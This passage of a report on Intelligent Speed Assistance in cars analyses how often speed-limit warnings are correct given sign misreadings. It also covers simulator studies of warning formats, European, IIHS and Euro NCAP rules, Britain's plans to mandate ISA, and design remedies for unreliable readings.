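So 19 of the 23 warnings, or about 83%, are correct. In general, if *s* is the share of changes at which the driver is speeding and *e* is the share that the car misreads, the share of correct warnings is

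*s*(1 − *e*/2) ÷ [*s*(1 − *e*/2) + (1 − *s*) × *e*/2]

| Event-based accuracy | Driver above the limit at 20 of 100 changes | Driver above the limit at 5 of 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% of warnings correct | 91% of warnings correct |
| 90% | 83% | 50% |
| 74.3% (Thatcham's MG ZS) | 63% | 26% |

Both drivers have equally accurate displays, but the careful driver hears mostly false warnings in the MG because they rarely speed. On a 30 km commute with 15 changes of limit, they would get nearly two false warnings per trip and about two correct ones every three trips. ISA may therefore annoy careful drivers, who need it least.

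The calculation assumes that every reading that is too low triggers a warning, but a driver doing 35 km/h in a 50 zone gets no warning if the car shows 40. If only half of the readings that are too low triggered a warning, the MG's figures would rise from 63% to 77% and from 26% to 42%. The calculation also assumes that every reading that is too high prevents a correct warning, although a driver doing 60 in a 30 zone would still get one if the car showed 40.

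The even split between high and low readings is a guess, because Thatcham's published scores don't separate the two. If all the MG's misreadings were too low, only about half the warnings would be correct for the driver who speeds at 20 changes. If they were all too high, every warning would be correct, but the car would fail to warn the driver a quarter of the times it should.

### Commands and notifications

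In 1997 the Federal Highway Administration published a simulator experiment on how cars should word and present road messages. It tested 32 drivers, half of them under 30 and half aged 66 to 83. Each drove 16 scenarios of about six minutes, each with four events such as an icy road or a blocked lane. Some messages were commands ("Merge left"). Others were notifications, which described the problem and left the response to the driver ("Lane blocked by accident").

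The researchers measured compliance as a percentage that combined how far, how quickly and for how long drivers slowed down or changed lanes. When only the car gave the warning, compliance was 64.8% with commands and 53.2% with notifications.

They also varied where the warnings appeared. In the last condition in the table, drivers got an in-car message for one event, a roadside sign for another, and no warning for the other two.

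| Source of the warning | Compliance | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Car and roadside sign | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Car only | 59.0% | 8.5 |
| Roadside sign only | 44.3% | 2.7 |
| Mostly no warning | 39.0% | 2.9 |

Drivers complied most when they had only in-car messages, but they also crashed about three times as often as with roadside signs alone. The Federal Highway Administration attributes the additional crashes to over-reliance on the messages. Overload is a less likely explanation, because drivers did not report more mental effort with in-car messages. They answered questions about their surroundings less accurately when they had only those messages.

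A correct message can still lead to a crash if the driver obeys without looking. The simulated road had cars passing in the left lane, so a driver who followed "Merge left" at once could hit one. Similarly, a driver who brakes as soon as the car warns of a lower limit may not have checked the mirror.

The crash figures may be unreliable. The four rates in the table average 4.4 per hour, but the report gives rates of 8.0 for commands and 6.5 for notifications, which should cover the same drives. One set is probably wrong, or the researchers calculated it differently.

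The evidence that commands themselves are less safe is modest. The difference between 8.0 and 6.5 crashes was not statistically significant. Speed was less steady after commands, but a driver who obeys "Reduce speed" more fully will change speed more. Drivers did rate their own driving as less safe with commands (72.2 out of 100, compared with 76.6).

### Sound, text and position

In that experiment, compliance and crashes did not differ significantly between spoken and written messages. Drivers pressed a button to acknowledge 92% of the written messages and 85% of the spoken ones. They trusted spoken messages more at first, but this trust fell further when the system stopped giving messages regularly. The Federal Highway Administration therefore recommends text where in-car information is not always available.

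The position of messages had little consistent effect. Older drivers complied more when messages appeared in several places than when they appeared on one central display (54.4% compared with 44.8%), while younger drivers complied about equally with both.

In three later simulator experiments, which the Federal Highway Administration published in 1999, drivers of all ages understood icons and text well and remembered them 50 seconds later. Short sounds that stood for a message were unsuitable for older drivers. A tone can attract attention, but the driver may therefore need a symbol or words to know what it means.

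Yan, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Effect of In-Vehicle Audio Warning System on Driver’s Speed Control Performance*, tested spoken speeding warnings on 41 drivers in a Beijing simulator. The drivers approached a city where the limit fell from 80 to 40 km/h. Each made the approach four times, in random order: with an ordinary sign, a lit sign, the spoken warning, and both the spoken warning and the lit sign.

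The voice spoke as the car passed the sign, 320 metres before the city. It announced the city and the 40 km/h limit, then adapted the rest of the message to the driver's speed. A driver doing over 70 km/h heard that they were speeding excessively and should slow down at once.

Three hundred metres after the sign, drivers averaged 40.3 km/h with the voice and 44.6 km/h with the ordinary sign alone. The standard deviation also fell from 10.6 to 5.9 km/h, which suggests that the voice mainly slowed the fastest drivers. The voice cut the odds of entering the city more than 20% over the limit by about 80%. For a man with little driving experience, the modelled probability of doing so fell from about 25% to 6%.

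The voice alone seemed to work better than the voice with the lit sign, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Yan and colleagues suggest that drivers paid less attention to the voice once they had seen the sign.

These spoken messages took 4 to 7 seconds, during which the car travelled 40 to 100 metres. That is long for a warning, but a driver who remembers the sign can compare it with the spoken limit, which a tone doesn't allow. Every spoken message named the limit and most also told the driver to slow down, so the experiment can't show which part worked.

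### Why an effective format makes errors more costly

Neither the American nor the Beijing experiment gave drivers false warnings. Drivers would probably also have followed false warnings presented in the more persuasive formats.

Let *p* be the share of warnings that are correct and *c* the share that the driver follows. If following a correct warning does an amount of good *B*, and following a false one does an amount of harm *H*, the average benefit per warning is

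*c* × [*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*]

A more persuasive format raises *c*, which multiplies both the good and the harm, so it helps only if the part in square brackets is positive. If 63% of warnings are correct, the harm from following a false warning must be less than 1.7 times the good from following a correct one. If 26% are correct, the harm must be less than about a third of the good.

Treating the compliance figures for commands and notifications as the share of warnings that drivers follow gives a rough estimate. In the MG, the driver who speeds at 20 of 100 changes would follow about 2.0 more correct warnings and 1.2 more false ones with commands than with notifications. The careful driver would follow only about 0.5 more correct warnings but 1.4 more false ones.

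*H* is usually small for a sound that prompts the driver to slow down, perhaps a few seconds lost and an impatient driver behind. It is much larger if the car brakes by itself on a motorway. Automatic braking should therefore require a more reliable reading than a warning sound does.

The same argument applies when the car is silent. A driver who has learned to slow down at every beep may take silence to mean their speed is legal, but if the displayed limit is too high, the car can stay silent while they are speeding.

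In its 1997 report, the Federal Highway Administration suggests that unreliable systems use notifications rather than commands, because a notification gives the driver a reason to weigh against what they can see. For example, a driver can check "New limit: 50" but not "Slow down". Part of the report's argument comes from research in which teams did worse under a misinformed authoritarian leader than under a misinformed democratic one. The advice is sensible, although leadership research is a distant analogy for a dashboard.

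### The European rules on warnings

The European Commission lets carmakers choose between a sound, a signal through the accelerator pedal and automatic speed control.

Where a sound or pedal signal follows a flashing display, the delay depends on how far the car's speed is above the displayed limit. At a steady speed, the delay is 6 seconds just above the limit, 5 seconds at 10% above, 4 seconds at 20% and 3 seconds at 30%. This suits real speeding, but the largest misreadings also produce the quickest false alarms. A driver doing a legal 50 km/h hears the sound after 3 seconds if the car wrongly shows a limit of 30. The delay prevents false alarms when the car corrects the error before the signal starts.

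The warning sound may last no more than 5 seconds, to limit annoyance. The car can warn again once its speed has dropped below the displayed limit and risen above it again. Obeying a false warning and then returning to the real limit therefore triggers the sound a second time, whereas ignoring the warning may not.

If the car shows the limit all the time, it must also make a subtle sound whenever the displayed limit changes. Carmakers may let drivers turn this sound off permanently, but not the speeding warning, because ISA has to come back on each time the car starts.

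Two optional controls would make false warnings easier to tolerate. A carmaker may let the driver mute the sound but keep the flashing display, or provide a button that ends a single warning. A driver who has just seen the real sign can use the button to dismiss one error without turning off the system for the rest of the trip.

The choice of formats was controversial. In a memorandum on the regulation, the European Commission notes that the consultation raised questions about how effective the sound warning was and how much it might annoy drivers. ETSC had asked the Commission to exclude both the sound and the vibrating pedal as "neither appropriate nor effective". In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, ETSC prefers systems that cut engine power at the limit, which it calls the most effective and appreciated. That may well be right when the reading is correct,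 but when it is too low, the driver has to press harder on the pedal just to keep a legal speed.

### The American draft and Euro NCAP's scheme

The IIHS draft protocol of June 2026 and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) are voluntary rating schemes, so they influence carmakers through publicity.

| | European regulation | IIHS draft | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at each start | Required | Tested | Required |
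| Speed at which the warning matters | Just above the displayed limit | 5–9, 10–14 and 15 mph or more above the sign | Any speed above the limit |
| Type of warning | Sound, pedal or speed control, mostly with a flashing display | Not yet specified | Flashing sign or a visual signal beside it |
| Accuracy on public roads | 90% by distance | No test | Over 80% by distance, plus a score by event |

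IIHS runs its tests on a straight track in daylight and dry weather, with clean 25 and 45 mph signs. A car that often misreads signs in traffic could still do well on them. IIHS will decide how to score the results after a first round of testing.

Its speed bands allow a warning with an *offset*, which sounds only when the car is some way above the displayed limit. An offset also removes false warnings. If the car shows 30 mph in a 40 mph zone and warns only when the driver is more than 10 mph over, a driver doing 40 mph hears nothing. Most of the Tesla's errors in Thatcham's test were 10 mph. But a driver doing 39 mph in a real 30 mph zone hears nothing either.

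Some evidence suggests that a smaller offset still works. In a trial cited by IIHS, frequent American speeders who volunteered to drive with a warning that came on at 8 mph over the limit spent much less time above that threshold. European rules allow a tolerance of no more than 3% of the displayed limit and 1 km/h on the speedometer.

IIHS testers also choose the highest offset, then switch the car off and on again to see whether the system keeps it. They run the test with whatever setting remains, so if the system keeps a 15 mph offset, they test its warnings at that offset.

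Euro NCAP gives up to 20 points for speed assistance. Up to 4 of these are for accuracy, with 2 measured by distance and 2 by event. The event score also counts moments when the display changes although the limit has not, so it penalises a car that switches to the limit on an exit sign while continuing along a motorway. The protocol prints the threshold for this score as "80 -10%", which may mean 70%. If the MG scored the same 74.3% on Euro NCAP's route, it would earn the points with a 70% threshold but not with an 80% one.

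Urban driving has little effect on the distance score, because urban roads make up only 5% to 10% of the route in each country and motorways at least 60%. A car could show the wrong limit on every urban kilometre and still score 90% by distance if it was right everywhere else. These errors should lower the event score more, because limits change more often in towns.

A car can earn 8 Euro NCAP points for adaptive cruise control that takes its set speed from the displayed limit, twice as many as for displaying the right limit. It earns the same points whether or not the driver has to confirm each change, so carmakers don't improve the rating by requiring confirmation.

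Other parts of the scheme do encourage caution. If a sign sets a lower limit for rain or certain hours and the car can't tell whether it applies, the car must at least show that a conditional limit exists. Cars also earn 2 points for receiving speed limit data continuously, or 1 point for receiving updates at least every three months. European law requires only annual updates.

### Britain has not yet made ISA compulsory

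Press accounts conflict on whether British law requires ISA. The trade site FleetPoint's report on Thatcham's tests says that ISA became mandatory on new vehicles in the UK and the European Union in July 2024. Highways News' *ISA* repeats another outlet's claim about "mandatory" speed limiters in UK dealerships, but adds that the UK had not adopted the European rule.

Official documents show that Great Britain had no such requirement in the first half of 2026. The government's consultation that year, *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval*, proposes making 18 technologies compulsory. Bodyshop Magazine's *Government to mandate 18 vehicle safety technologies* lists ISA among them and quotes the government's response that it "intends to proceed" with the package.

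That response came on 16 July 2026, according to Brake's *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*. Brake expects all new vehicles to have the technology from 2027, but the government still had to draft the legislation, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). New vehicle types will have to comply 12 months after the legislation takes effect, and all newly registered vehicles later.

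Northern Ireland already applies the European rules. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* reports that almost every new car in Great Britain has ISA anyway, because carmakers build British cars to much the same specification as European ones. The site says legislation is why ISA turns back on every time the car starts, but in Great Britain this was still the carmakers' choice.

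Because of the delay, Britain could set a stricter accuracy test than Europe's, as Thatcham wants. But Road Safety GB reports that the plan is to align with international standards, which makes a separate British test less likely. *Vehicle safety plans confirmed*, from the vehicle rental and leasing trade body BVRLA, says the government has promised to monitor how the technologies perform in use.

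### Remedies for an unreliable reading

The last column of the table covers the two simulator experiments on message format, one by the Federal Highway Administration in 1997 and one by Yan and colleagues.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tested on drivers in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications instead of commands | Obeying without checking | Yes, with missing messages but no false ones |
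| Roadside signs kept alongside in-car messages | Depending on the car alone | Yes, with missing messages but no false ones |
| Rejecting limits that do not exist in law | Absurd readings | No |
| A question mark, or no value, when camera and map disagree | False warnings | Indirectly, through missing messages |
| Naming the source of the limit | Trusting every reading equally | No |
| Confirmation before cruise speed changes | Sudden braking or acceleration | No |
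| Advice to put the real sign first | Over-reliance | No |

Thatcham's engineer proposed a filter that rejects speed limits that do not exist in law. This is probably the cheapest remedy, since the software needs only a list of limits for each country, but the car must be able to identify which country it is in. After rejecting a reading, the car should show that it has no reliable limit instead of returning to the previous one.

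A filter would still pass any error that matches a legal limit somewhere in the country, such as the 85 mph that McAfee produced with tape. Absurd readings also remind drivers that the system makes mistakes, so removing them may make the remaining, plausible errors more believable. This is a reason to use the filter alongside other remedies.

The question mark in the European rules covers only assumed speed limits. When the camera and the map disagree, the car can display either limit as if it were certain.

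Suppose instead that the car treats a limit as certain only when the camera and the map agree. If the camera is wrong at 10% of speed limit changes and the map at 15%, and their errors are independent, both are right at 76.5% of changes and both are wrong at 1.5%. They disagree at the remaining 22%, or slightly more if they sometimes give different wrong limits.

If the car sounds a warning only when the sources agree, then for the driver who speeds at 5 of 100 changes, false warnings fall from about 4.8 with the camera alone to 0.7, while correct warnings fall from about 4.8 to 3.9. The share of warnings that are correct rises from 50% to 84%. When the sources disagree, the car could still show the more likely number silently, with a question mark.

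The assumption that camera and map errors are independent is optimistic, because some maps get their limits from the cameras of passing cars and may repeat the same mistake. Roadworks are a harder problem. If the camera reads 60 and the map gives 110, the car may be entering roadworks or passing an exit sign, and comparing the two doesn't show which. A system that stays silent would avoid a false warning at the exit, but it would also fail to warn a driver entering roadworks about the lower limit.

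Current tests also discourage carmakers from leaving the display blank when the reading is uncertain. The European Commission and Euro NCAP both score cars on the share of distance over which they show the correct limit, so a blank appears to earn no more than a wrong limit, and a carmaker does better by guessing. A fairer score would penalise a wrong limit more than a blank.

Blanks may also reduce trust. In the 1997 experiment, drivers' trust fell when the car stopped giving messages regularly, and it fell much more among the younger drivers. Neither experiment tested a question mark, so they can't show whether drivers would notice one or know how to respond. The data for such a display may already exist, since the map industry's guideline by van der Laan and colleagues has a section on labelling confidence levels.

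A small camera or map symbol beside the speed limit would show drivers where the number came from and help them know when to doubt it. Map limits are less reliable at roadworks, and camera limits are less reliable beside motorway exits. If the Tesla in Brussels took its false 50 km/h limit from the map, a change of symbol would have given the driver a clue that the limit might be wrong.

The symbol gives drivers one more thing to read at a glance, and it helps only those who know how cameras and maps go wrong. European rules permit extra information with the displayed limit, but most of it concerns plates under the sign. Carmakers could cheaply test in a simulator whether the symbol makes drivers more likely to doubt wrong readings.

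The Volkswagen driver could have been spared the sudden braking at 130 km/h if the car had asked for confirmation before changing its cruise speed. Under the European rules, a car on cruise control that stays above the displayed limit must either slow down by itself or give a visual warning and a sound. If the carmaker chooses the warning, a false reading causes a few seconds of noise instead of a sudden loss of speed.

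Asking the driver to confirm a correct reading delays the response. A car at 80 km/h travels 67 metres while its driver takes three seconds to confirm a lower limit. Drivers may also get used to pressing the button without looking at the sign, particularly if most prompts are correct. Confirmation then protects them only from numbers that look absurd.

As a compromise, the car could ask the driver to confirm every speed increase and any unusually large reduction, but make smaller reductions automatically. An unconfirmed increase can put the car over the limit, while a moderate reduction is usually safe if the car slows gently. This is a judgement about which errors are more harmful, and it needs to be tested with drivers who receive both correct and false prompts.

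**Telling drivers to put the real sign first** costs almost nothing, and the European Commission already requires owner's manuals to explain that the driver remains responsible for observing the actual limit. But a line in a manual is easy to miss or forget. The Federal Highway Administration went further in 1997 and recommended extra training for younger drivers to keep them from relying too much on in-car messages.

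The instruction should be specific, such as "if the number and the sign differ, follow the sign." Drivers then know what to do when the car misreads a sign, whereas "check the signs" requires constant attention. Drivers who never saw the sign can't use this instruction and need another sign further on, so road authorities should keep putting up repeaters even when every car has a display.
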